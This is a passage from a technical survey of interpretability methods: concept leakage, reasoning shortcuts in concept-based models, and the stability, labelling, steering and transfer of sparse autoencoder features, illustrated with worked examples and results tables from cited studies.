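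*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a simpler comparison between two linear classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the predicted ones. It counts any advantage of the second as leakage. It repeats the comparison using only the first concept, then the first two, and so on, and averages the gaps. This is easy to calculate, but a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

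A low score can also mean that a model ignores its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied CTL and ICL to four kinds of model, with one training run each:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

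The last model's concepts appear to carry almost no other information, but the model predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Extra information in the concepts therefore wouldn't help it predict the label, and a list of its concepts wouldn't explain its decision.

Some researchers consider leakage useful. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the task can help when the concepts are incomplete, if designers control it, but that information about one concept in another is always undesirable. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that removing a model's *bypass*, a separate route from the image to the predictor, can make predictions much less accurate. A bypass might keep information about spread out of the "tumour grade" concept, since that information could reach the predictor separately. The doctor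 would still need to know how much of the recommendation came through the bypass, because the list of named concepts doesn't include that part.

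## Checking for wrong concepts behind correct predictions

A dimension can pass every leakage test and still have the wrong name, because it may carry less information than the name implies. Suppose a network receives pictures of two handwritten digits and must output whether their sum is odd or even. It is a concept-based model, so it first assigns each picture a value from 0 to 9. Its last step, the *inference layer*, computes the answer from the two values. The designers call the values "first digit" and "second digit".

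The network can get every answer right without distinguishing a 3 from a 7. If it assigns 0 to every even digit and 1 to every odd one, a 3 and a 6 become 1 and 0, whose sum is odd, just as 3 + 6 is. Each value depends only on one digit, so D1 holds. But a reader who sees "first digit: 1" next to a picture of a 7 gets the wrong explanation for a correct answer.

A *reasoning shortcut* is a solution that predicts the training labels correctly through concepts with unintended meanings. For example, a driving model might confuse pedestrians with red lights, since the car has to stop for both. The shortcut may do no harm until someone reads the concepts or uses them for another task.

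Researchers first studied shortcuts in *neuro-symbolic* models, whose inference layer usually applies rules that somebody wrote down beforehand. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, extend the analysis to models that learn the inference layer as well. The concepts and the layer can then go wrong together, which they call a *joint reasoning shortcut*. In their example, the training pairs include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. The network reduces each digit to 0 or 1 and subtracts the second value from the first:

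| Pair | Values | Difference | Correct answer (1 = odd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd, even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even, odd (not in training) | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 |

The rule is simpler than adding two digits and taking the parity, and nothing in the training data contradicts it.

### Intended semantics

To rule out both kinds of error, Bortolotti and colleagues define what it means for a model to have the *intended semantics*. As before, α maps the true factor values g to the model's concept values c. The inference layer is a second map, β, from concept values to labels, and β\* is the correct rule. The model has the intended semantics if

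$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P_\pi\, g) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P_\pi^{-1}\,\psi^{-1}(c)\big)$$

Here P_π reorders the concepts, and ψ relabels the values of each concept separately without giving two values the same label. The second equation requires the inference layer to undo both changes before it applies the correct rule. Suppose the task is to add the digits, and the network assigns 9 − g to every digit g. A 2 and a 4 become 7 and 5, so the layer has to compute 18 − (7 + 5) = 6.

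Three of the paper's authors had developed the monotonic definition of alignment in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, and the new paper notes that the earlier account ignores the inference layer. The two definitions disagree about several simple models of a pair of digits (a, b):

| Model | Intended semantics | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts (9 − a, 9 − b), and the layer undoes the change | Yes | Yes |
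| Digits shuffled in no particular order, and the layer undoes the shuffle | Yes | No, the order is lost |
| Concepts (a, a, b) and a correct layer | No, one concept too many | Yes |
| Concepts (a, b), but the layer is wrong for some pairs | No | Yes |
| Only the parity of each digit | No | No |

The second row is the most important for naming, because the new definition accepts any relabelling of the digits, including those D2 would reject. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls solutions that differ in this way equivalent, since someone can rename the values afterwards. That seems right for shapes or colours, but shuffled digits or sizes would still be hard to read.

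The new definition is also stricter about noise. An aligned dimension only has to be right on average, but a model with the intended semantics must always assign the same concept values to the same factors.

### Counting shortcuts

Whether a task allows shortcuts is partly a matter of counting. Bortolotti and colleagues count the *deterministic* solutions, in which every setting of the factors gives one set of concept values and every set of concept values gives one label. The number of joint shortcuts is

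$$\#\{(\alpha, \beta) : \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in training}\} \;-\; \#\{(\alpha, \beta) \text{ with the intended semantics}\}$$

With only the digits 0, 1 and 2, we can count them by hand. Assume that the same part of the network reads both digits and that every pair occurs in training. If the layer already applies the correct parity rule, six ways of reading the digits give perfect answers:

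| Reading of 0 | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |

The first row is correct, and the other five are shortcuts. The last two rows work because changing the parity of both digits doesn't change the parity of their sum.

If the network also learns the layer, it can give the three digits three different values in six ways. The training pairs then determine the whole layer, so these six solutions have the intended semantics. The network can also merge 0 and 2 while keeping 1 separate, in six ways. Only two values then occur, so training determines the layer's answer for four of the nine possible pairs of values. The other five answers are arbitrary, so each of these six assignments allows 2⁵ = 32 layers, which gives 6 × 32 = 192 shortcuts.

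The row that swaps 0 and 2 is a shortcut only when the layer is fixed, because a written rule then specifies which value means 0 and the swap attaches the wrong name. If the network learns the layer, the values have no names until somebody assigns them.

For digits 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with a fixed layer and about 100,000 with a learned one. The method above gives 179 and about 58 million, respectively, for that range, and 31 and 55,296 for digits 0 to 3, so they must have used a different range or different assumptions about the network. By either count, learning the layer multiplies the number of shortcuts by more than a thousand.

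### When correct labels are enough

Some tasks have no shortcuts, such as outputting the sum of two digits rather than just its parity. If the network mapped 3 and 7 to the same value, it would give the same answer for two 3s as for two 7s, but the sums are 6 and 14. Every digit therefore needs its own value, and the training pairs then determine the layer's answer for every combination.

Bortolotti and colleagues prove that in such cases the labels are enough. If a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every model that fits the data perfectly has the intended semantics, even if its concept values are probabilities. They make three assumptions:

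- *Invertibility.* The input determines the factors. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7 would break this.
- *Deterministic knowledge.* The factors determine the label, with no element of chance.
- *Extremality.* If two sets of concept values lead to different labels, the layer must be less certain about a mixture of them than about at least one of the two on its own.

Suppose the network is certain that one digit is a 2 but gives the other a 60 per cent chance of being a 3 and a 40 per cent chance of being a 4. A layer that weighs these probabilities gives "odd" a probability of 0.6, so training penalises the uncertainty. A layer that first rounds each reading to its most likely digit violates extremality. It would answer "odd" with certainty, so training could leave the 40 per cent chance of a 4 in place. The proof treats an uncertain model as a mixture of deterministic ones. Under extremality,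 mixing readings that lead to different labels makes the correct label less certain, so no such mixture can fit the data perfectly. According to the paper, most of the architectures in its experiments satisfy the assumption.

The no-shortcuts condition is much harder to meet. If a network reads the whole input at once, it can merge any two combinations of factors that share a label. Labels alone prevent this only if every combination has its own label and appears in training. Even addition doesn't meet that requirement, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) both sum to 1. It avoids shortcuts only because the same network processes each digit separately, without access to the other.

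### What the models learned

In the experiments, Bortolotti and colleagues trained models on labels without any concept annotations. They then used Hungarian matching to pair the learned values with the true ones, and scored the concepts by F1, which penalises both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. To score the inference layer, they translated the true concepts into the model's own values, fed them to the layer and checked its answers. A concept bottleneck model gave these results, averaged over five runs:

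| Task | Labels | Concepts | Inference layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Parity of the sum | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Clevr | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Driving scenes | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

The parity result is close to the score the odd-or-even shortcut would produce. If a network uses one value for all five even digits and another for all five odd ones, the matching can pair these values with only two digits. For each of the two, the network finds every example but is right only a fifth of the time when it predicts that digit, which gives an F1 of 0.33. The other eight digits score 0, so the average is 0.07. Two other models that learned their own inference layer scored 0.07, and both used only two of the ten available values.

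The shortcut also explains the layer's score. With two values in use, training covers four of the 100 possible pairs, and the layer's answers for the other 96 are close to random.

Giving the model the correct rule helped only partly. DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic model with the parity rule built in, scored 0.99 on labels but 0.43 on concepts.

The Clevr scenes used here are rendered images with two to four objects each, and the class depends on rules such as "a large cube and a large cylinder". Only blue and yellow appear in the rules, so a network can predict the labels without distinguishing the other six colours. The driving scenes are real photographs with 21 yes-or-no concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues see the same trend there, but the evidence is weaker because the theory concerns models that predict the labels perfectly. The label score on the driving scenes is 0.62, so some of the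 concept errors may be ordinary mistakes.

The addition task also shows how much the guarantee depends on its assumptions. The bottleneck model's training included a small *entropy* term, which rewards the model for spreading its readings over all the available values. Without that term, the concept score fell to 0.74 and the layer's score to 0.37, but the label score stayed at 0.98, so a team that saw only the labels would not have noticed the drop.

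### Pairs that never appeared in training

Bortolotti and colleagues next trained the bottleneck model without any pairs in which an even digit comes before an odd one, and tested it on exactly those pairs. They could give it the true digits for the training images, supervise the layer by feeding it true digits and asking for the correct label, or do both:

| Supervision | Labels, familiar pairs | Labels, unseen pairs |
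|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Inference layer only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concepts only | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing. In training, every pair that began with an even digit had an even sum. The unseen pairs also all begin with an even digit, but their sums are odd, so a model that learned the training pattern would get all of them wrong.

Full concept supervision determines which digits the concepts represent, but not the rule the layer applies to them. The layer never receives an even digit followed by an odd one during training, so it can still apply a rule that fails on such pairs, and the label score reaches only 0.40. Naming the concepts correctly therefore doesn't guarantee that the model uses them correctly.

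It is less clear why supervising only the layer had no effect. Addition gives the same result in either order, so a layer that had learned parity and received definite digits should have handled the unseen pairs. Either the layer was still wrong for some values, or the network gave it uncertain digit readings that the supervision didn't cover.

Even with both kinds of supervision, the layer scored only 0.69 (standard deviation 0.27) on the unseen combinations, so its success on the labels doesn't show that it learned the rule.

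### Attempts to remove shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues also tried several standard remedies on the ordinary parity task and on Clevr, with different amounts of concept supervision:

| Remedy | Intended effect | Result on parity |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Fix the meaning of each value | Every score improved |
| Supervising the inference layer | Fix the rule | Little or no benefit |
| Rebuilding the image from the concepts | Make merged digits costly | No gain in concepts or layer |
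| Entropy term | Use all the available values | No gain in concepts or layer |
| Contrastive learning | Give altered copies of an image the same reading and other images different ones | Less merging, but no gain in concepts or layer |

Combining the last three didn't improve the concepts or the layer either, and the results on Clevr were similar. It's not surprising that layer supervision failed, since the parity task has shortcuts even when the layer is correct.

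Contrastive learning kept more of the values distinct, but distinct values can still stand for the wrong digits. In the same study, a self-explaining network that also reconstructs its input merged almost no values on the parity task, yet scored only 0.49 on concepts. Checking only whether a model uses every value would not detect these wrong concepts.

Another option is to train on several tasks that share concepts. If the network reads each digit separately, requiring it to output the sum as well as the parity would remove the shortcuts. For a network that reads the whole input at once, the paper's appendix shows that even an ideal set of extra tasks guarantees only that α is invertible. Each pair of digits gets its own pair of values, but the network can assign the 100 pairs of values in any order, so each value may depend on both digits.

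### Reporting the uncertainty

If the training data doesn't determine which of several concepts is correct, a model's output could at least reflect that uncertainty. Many neuro-symbolic models instead confidently predict one of the indistinguishable options without evidence, because they treat their concepts as independent. One remedy from 2024, BEARS, trains several concept readers, encourages their outputs to differ, and averages them.

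Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, get a similar result from a single network. They first find all the reversible relabellings of the concepts that leave every label unchanged. These form a set Γ, which can be computed from the rules. They then average the network's probabilities over this set:

$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|\Gamma|} \sum_{\sigma \in \Gamma} p\big(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x\big)$$

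With the digits 0, 1 and 2 and a fixed parity rule, Γ contains two relabellings, one that changes nothing and one that swaps 0 and 2. Suppose that for a picture of a 2, the network assigns a probability of 0.97 to "0" and 0.03 to "2". Averaging over the two relabellings gives both 0 and 2 a probability of 0.5. The predicted label stays the same because both digits are even, but the equal probabilities show the reader that the model can't distinguish them. On shortcut tasks with handwritten digits, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that their method was better *calibrated* than an ensemble trained for diversity, meaning that its predicted probabilities were closer to how often it was right.

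The method considers only reversible relabellings, but many shortcuts merge concepts. Two of the five shortcuts in the three-digit example label both 0 and 2 as "1". Swapping 0 and 2 in the output doesn't change a "1", so the network still labels a picture of a 0 as "1" with full confidence. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf acknowledge that their formula is exact only when the relabellings are a true symmetry of the data, and suggest ensembles or more expressive models for other cases.

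A team with explicit rules can look for the problem before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a logic problem. It checks whether the rules allow only one mapping to the concepts, and traces any extra mappings to symmetries in the rules. If there are several mappings, a few concept labels may be enough to choose between them. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit, and only the assignment that matches these images counts as correct. In the small example, labelled images of 0, 1 and 2 would rule out all five shortcuts. But the labels extend to other images only if the network treats every 0 as similar to the labelled one, which is a much safer assumption for handwritten digits than for pedestrians.

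## Naming features inside an already trained model

Most of the remedies so far work during training. Explaining an existing language model usually means working from its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes, without changing its weights. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so a single name rarely fits it. A post-hoc explainer uses the activations to compute new values, the extracted concepts Ĥ, and people name those instead.

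### Faithful, aligned, or both

*Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* distinguishes the faithfulness of such an explainer from its alignment. Faithfulness depends on the map from the model's representation M to the extracted concepts Ĥ, while alignment depends on the map from the person's concepts H to Ĥ, and an explainer can have either property without the other.

Suppose a layer's two activations are blends of size s and hue h, M₁ = 0.6s + 0.4h and M₂ = 0.4s + 0.6h, and the network's final score is 3M₂ − 2M₁. The size terms cancel and the score equals h, so it depends only on hue.

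| Extracted concepts | Faithful? | Aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| M₁ and M₂, copied unchanged | Yes | No, each mixes size and hue |
| 3M₁ − 2M₂, which equals size | No, the score depends on hue | Yes |
| 3M₁ − 2M₂ and 3M₂ − 2M₁ | Yes | Yes |

The explainer in the second row would mislead people even though its one concept has a perfectly accurate name. If the large sprites in the test images were mostly blue, size would predict the score well, and "because it is large" would look like a good explanation.

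In the first and third rows, the extraction is invertible. The article calls this a solid basis for faithfulness, because any link between the activations and the prediction can be restated in terms of the extracted concepts, and any statement about the concepts can be converted back into one about the activations. The converted version may be too complicated to understand, according to the article. The first row also shows that invertibility does not produce alignment.

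Invertibility is hard to achieve with a short list of names. Reconstructing a thousand independent activations generally requires about a thousand extracted values, and nobody has names for most of them. A 2020 method by Esser and colleagues trains an invertible network to convert activations into concepts, but most explanation methods lose some information.

### Probes for concepts on a list

If the team already has a list of concepts, it can label some examples and train a *linear probe* for each one. A probe for "large" is a small classifier that takes the activations m and computes

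$$p(\text{large} \mid m) = \sigma(w \cdot m + b)$$

where the weights w and the offset b come from training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The direction of w is the *concept activation vector*, along which TCAV measures the sensitivity of a class score.

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still make this measurement misleading. In the sprite example, the boundary between large and small sprites is where 3M₁ − 2M₂ crosses some threshold, so a perfect probe has weights proportional to (3, −2). The score 3M₂ − 2M₁ has gradient (−2, 3). Its rate of change along the probe's weights is

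$$(-2)(3) + (3)(-2) = -12$$

This would wrongly suggest that the network is highly sensitive to size, because moving the activations by (3, −2) raises the size value by 13 but also lowers the hue value by 12. When a sprite actually grows, the activations move along (0.6, 0.4). The score's rate of change in that direction is (−2)(0.6) + (3)(0.4) = 0, so the network ignores size.

So the best direction for reading a concept is generally not the direction that changes only that concept. In an example like this, the two are the same only if the layer stores its concepts along perpendicular directions. A team that wants to edit the model needs to test the editing direction separately, even if the probe classifies well.

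### Sparse autoencoders

Without a list of concepts, the team can look for structure in the activations and name it afterwards. The most common choice for language models is now the sparse autoencoder, which turns the activations m into its long list of features z and then rebuilds them:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, m + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here σ is a function that sets most features to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the layer, so the rebuilt activations are a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the activations accurately with few active features. The *TopK* version keeps the k largest features and sets all others to zero.

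Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, used TopK autoencoders to rebuild the activations of one layer of GPT-2 from 16,384 features, with 64 active for each token (a word or part of a word). The rebuilt activations accounted for about 89 per cent of the variance in the originals, so the extraction is not invertible, and the missing 11 per cent could affect the model's answer.

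The features come without names. A person, or more often a language model, reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a short description of what they have in common. These descriptions are based on what activates the feature, not on experiments that test how it affects the model's output.

### Which assumptions fix the concepts

Two extractors can both rebuild the activations perfectly and still disagree about what an edit means. To edit a concept, we convert the activations into concepts with an extractor e, change the concept, and convert back:

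$$m_{\text{new}} = e^{-1}\big(\text{edit}(e(m))\big)$$

In the sprite example, one extractor could output (s, h) and another (s, h − s). Both are invertible, and they always give the same value for size. With the first extractor, raising size by 0.2 while holding the other concept fixed leaves hue unchanged and moves the activations by (0.12, 0.08). With the second, the same edit holds h − s fixed, so hue also rises by 0.2, the activations move by (0.2, 0.2), and the network's score changes. The name "size" is accurate for both extractors, but the effect of editing size depends on which other concept the extractor outputs.

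Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, ask which assumptions rule out such rivals. They treat the activations as the product of hidden concepts. One set of assumptions restricts how the concepts are distributed, and another restricts how they turn into activations. A rival description has to satisfy both. Under some technical conditions, their main theorem says that the concepts are identifiable if

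$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{concepts}} \cap \mathcal{T}_{\text{mixing}} \subseteq \text{harmless changes}$$

where each 𝒯 contains the changes to the concepts that one set of assumptions allows. In linear ICA, for example, the assumption about mixing allows any invertible linear change, and requiring independent, non-Gaussian concepts with equal variances then leaves only their order and signs open.

The key assumption behind sparse autoencoders is sparsity. For example, suppose three concepts produce two activations, and only one concept is active at a time. Each concept has its own direction, so all the data lie on three lines through the origin. Any other set of three concepts that fits the data must use the same three lines, so it can differ from the original set only in order and scale.

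If two concepts can be active at once, the lines disappear, because any two directions can be combined to reach any point in the plane. To exclude such cases, Squires and Ravikumar use the *spark* of the matrix of concept directions, which is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If at most s concepts are active at a time, the condition is

$$\text{spark} > 2s$$

Suppose two different sets of concept values gave the same activations. Their difference would involve at most 2s concepts and produce zero activation, so the directions of those concepts would be linearly dependent. A spark above 2s makes this impossible. Squires and Ravikumar use this condition to rederive the classic result that the concepts are fixed up to order and scale.

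The result also requires that any combination of s concepts can occur. This seems doubtful for text, since features for past and present tense will rarely be active on the same word. Ordinary sparse autoencoders don't enforce the spark condition, so they don't have this guarantee. Checking the condition after training by testing each group of directions isn't feasible, because with 64 active features it covers every group of 128 directions out of 16,384.

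Even when the condition holds, it describes only the best possible solution. Training may stop at a worse solution, which may differ between runs.

### Do separate runs find the same features?

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired up the features with Hungarian matching, once using the directions that read each feature and once using those that rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.7. (This similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

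Separate runs shared 42 per cent of their features when each learned about 33,000 on a layer of Pythia-160M, but only 30 per cent when each learned 131,000 on a layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B. Adding more runs raised the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical run still had no match in any of the other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated how often each feature reappeared in another run. The average was about 75 per cent. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's results than it seems to, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder directions and used autoencoders with fewer features, which Paulo and Belrose had found agree more between runs.

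The type of autoencoder matters as well. In this table, "stable" features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and "unstable" ones in at most 5 per cent:

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (penalises total activity) | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK (works at several values of k) | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
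| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The ReLU version learns the most consistent features across training runs but reconstructs the activations least accurately, and consistency alone doesn't make its features the right ones. Longer training made the TopK version's features more stable, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

The threshold of 0.7 is also fairly loose for naming, because it allows two directions to be almost 46 degrees apart. At that angle, moving the activations along one direction shifts them about as far perpendicular to the other as along it. Two such features might fit the same label for what they detect and still have different effects when someone edits them.

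The features that did not reappear were mostly unimportant. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable and unstable features. Unstable features are active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent), so the researchers removed four times as many of them. Removing the stable features still did much more harm, both to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's next-token predictions.

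The unstable features were also more than noise, since the different directions produced by different runs lay in much the same region of the layer. Gerasimov and colleagues tested one explanation on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each example was the sum of eight features. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

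The autoencoders found the plane but not the individual directions in it, which fits the theory well. Eight active features would require a spark above 16, but any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3.

In GPT-2, the region has an effective size of about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, which is far too large for any one name to be informative. Giving the whole region one name, as with a block of dimensions, might work for the artificial plane.

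A team that can train an autoencoder several times can select the features that recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected features from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new autoencoder with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it rebuilt the activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder, with far fewer unstable features.

### How accurate are automatic labels?

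A common test for a label is *detection scoring*. A language model reads the label and a mix of passages, then predicts which ones activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose used 100 passages that activated each feature and 100 that did not, so guessing would be right about half the time. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8.

A label that scores 0.72 can be a poor guide to when a feature is active, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 1 per cent of ordinary passages, and its label gives the right classification for 72 per cent of active passages and 72 per cent of inactive ones. Out of 10,000 passages, the label would select 72 of the 100 that activate the feature and 2,772 that don't, so only about 2.5 per cent of the selected passages would activate it. A label with the same average score could do much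 better if it produced few false alarms, even though it would miss more of the active passages.

A high label score doesn't show that a feature is reproducible, either. In Paulo and Belrose's first run, one feature's label, "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10, and was labeled as a few characters inside a longer word. Paulo and Belrose chose this example to show the contrast, and on average features found in more runs did have better labels.

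Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of labels for stable ones, which were more often about phrases, grammar or meaning. GPT-5 could tell from the label alone whether a feature was stable, with 88 per cent accuracy.

Autoencoders trained on the activations of a GPT-2 model with random weights could still produce features whose labels got high detection scores. This is probably because even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives, so a feature that is active on percentage signs is easy to describe. The label may be correct, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything about percentages. Comparing runs revealed the problem, because few of the random model's features reappeared from one run to another.

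### Does steering change one concept?

Detection scores and comparisons between runs don't show what happens when someone changes a feature. Mueller and colleagues found that forcing a feature to a high value often changed unrelated concepts too, and they measured the size of these side effects in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences from a grammar that chooses among its rules at random with set probabilities. Each sentence had four known properties:

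- *Voice:* active or passive.
- *Tense:* past or present.
- *Sentiment:* positive, neutral or negative.
- *Domain:* news, science, fantasy or other.

To control the correlation between two properties, they added copies of sentences that combined chosen values, such as positive sentiment and science. This changed only the data used to train the probes and autoencoders, so the language models kept any associations they had learned from ordinary text.

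To compare how well each method separated the properties, the researchers first measured the correlation between each value, such as "positive", and its best-matching feature. Probes did best until the correlation between properties in the training data reached 0.9, although their results were steady only up to about 0.5. One of the best unsupervised methods learned from the differences between paired sentences whose properties changed. Its performance held up even when two properties were completely correlated, as the theory behind it predicts.

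Publicly available autoencoders trained on ordinary text did about as well as those trained on the special sentences, so a team may not need to collect special data before using an autoencoder. But for a team that already knows which concepts it wants, Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes.

The autoencoders' features had scored well on disentanglement, so Mueller and colleagues expected that changing one feature would affect only its own concept. They expected any failure to come from that concept changing too little.

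To *steer* the model, they set the best-matching feature for each value to five times its highest value in the training data. They added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild, so that its errors would not count as effects of steering. From the changes in the log-odds of every value, which they measured with probes, they calculated a ratio:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{|\text{change in the target value}|}{\sum |\text{change in each value of the other properties}|}$$

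The averages were mostly low. The two figures in each cell are for training data with correlations of 0.1 and 0.9:

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29, 0.31 | 0.25, 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84, 0.53 | 0.45, 0.67 |
| Trained on differences between sentences | 0.29, 0.50 | 0.37, 0.36 |

If we count every value in the list above, the other three properties have eight values between them when the target is "positive". A selectivity of 0.29 then means that each of the eight changed, on average, 43 per cent as much as the target. At 0.84, the figure is 15 per cent. (Adding more properties to the test would lower the ratio even if each side effect stayed the same size, so it isn't comparable between experiments.)

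A few features were fairly selective, and the best reached 1.29. The amount of correlation in the autoencoders' training data made no consistent difference, so it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects.

Mueller and colleagues then checked whether features interfere with each other. They steered two features separately, added the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum matched almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every case.

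Additive effects can still include large side effects. Suppose one feature raises "positive" by 2 and "science" by 1, and another raises "science" by 2 and "past" by 1. Steering both raises "science" by 3, the sum of their separate effects, but neither feature is selective. Some of the additivity is also automatic. The autoencoder's decoder is linear, so changing two features always moves the activations by the sum of the two separate movements. The new finding is that the rest of the model also responded almost additively.

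These figures may not generalise far. Setting a feature to five times its maximum is a very strong intervention, and weaker ones may have smaller side effects. The probes measured the last layer rather than the text the model would write. The sentences were simple, and both models are small by the standards of 2026.

The researchers also picked each feature because it detects a concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov had found in 2025 that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. That would explain some of the poor steering, and it would also mean that a label that accurately describes what a feature detects is wrong about its effect on the output.

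### Carrying labels to another model

Labelling thousands of features is expensive, so it would help to reuse the labels. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) proposes to label one model's features carefully, as a "Concept Atlas", and link other models to it with a simple linear map. Its preferred method is *Orthogonal Procrustes*. In the basic version, we run both models on the same texts and store the results as the rows of two matrices, A for the new model and B for the atlas. We then look for the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

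$$Q^* = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert AQ - B \rVert^2$$

The best Q can be calculated directly, without further training. The paper concludes that labels transfer well across a range of model families, and that people can use the atlas to find concepts in a new model and steer its output.

A rotation can align two models only as far as they arrange their concepts in the same way. Suppose the atlas stores size and hue along perpendicular directions, while the new model uses the blended pair from the start of the section, whose directions are about 23 degrees apart. Rotations preserve angles, so no rotation can match both directions to the atlas. Nelson and colleagues found with Pythia-160M that even two training runs of one small model may not match exactly.

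Individual names can also be wrong even when the overall fit is good. The fit minimises the total error over all the texts, and a feature that is active on 0.2 per cent of tokens contributes very little to that total, so the map could misplace it while barely increasing the error. Mistakes in the original labels also carry over. It would therefore be sensible to repeat the detection test on the new model for any label that matters, which still takes much less work than labelling everything again.

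### When an approximate name is enough

Names may not have to match a model's features perfectly. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* points out that people communicate successfully without agreeing exactly on what their words mean. Alignment also matters only for the concepts that appear in an explanation, and only for the values that occur. If a model sorts apples into ripe and unripe, its concept of "red" has to be accurate for apples, but a mistake about "blue" would do no harm. According to the article, how much misalignment to allow depends on the application.

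Paulo and Belrose take a similar view of sparse autoencoders, and suggest treating the features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This seems right for many everyday purposes. Someone looking for passages about court citations can use the feature with that label to narrow the search, and will notice any mistakes when reading the results. They don't need to care that another run would have produced a different feature. An approximate label is also a reasonable starting point for an experiment, since it gives researchers a hypothesis to test.

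Other uses require a complete list of features. Paulo and Belrose describe the hope that researchers could one day list every feature in a model and use the list to check that the model will never lie. Current features can't support this check. If no feature labelled "deception" is active, that may be because this particular training run didn't find one, or because the relevant information is in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

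Editing a model also requires stronger evidence. Suppose a team switches off a feature labelled "medical advice" before releasing a model. Even if the label is accurate for the passages that activate the feature, only tests on the edited model can show whether it still gives medical advice through other features and whether it has become worse at answering questions about biology or cooking.

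## Testing whether people understand the names

A dimension can pass all the tests described so far without anyone consulting the people who will read its name. Most of them compare the dimension with annotated factors, on the assumption that the reader has a concept for each factor. The earlier examples of the colour-blind viewer and the patient show how this assumption can fail, and *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* adds a third example, a ripening apple.

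### Readers whose concepts differ from the factors

Suppose a colour-blind viewer can't tell red sprites from green ones but can distinguish both from blue. A dimension that follows hue exactly might have the value 0 for red, 0.33 for green and 0.67 for blue, and every score based on the generative factors would be perfect. But if a sprite changed from red to green, the dimension named "colour" would change even though the viewer would see no change in colour.

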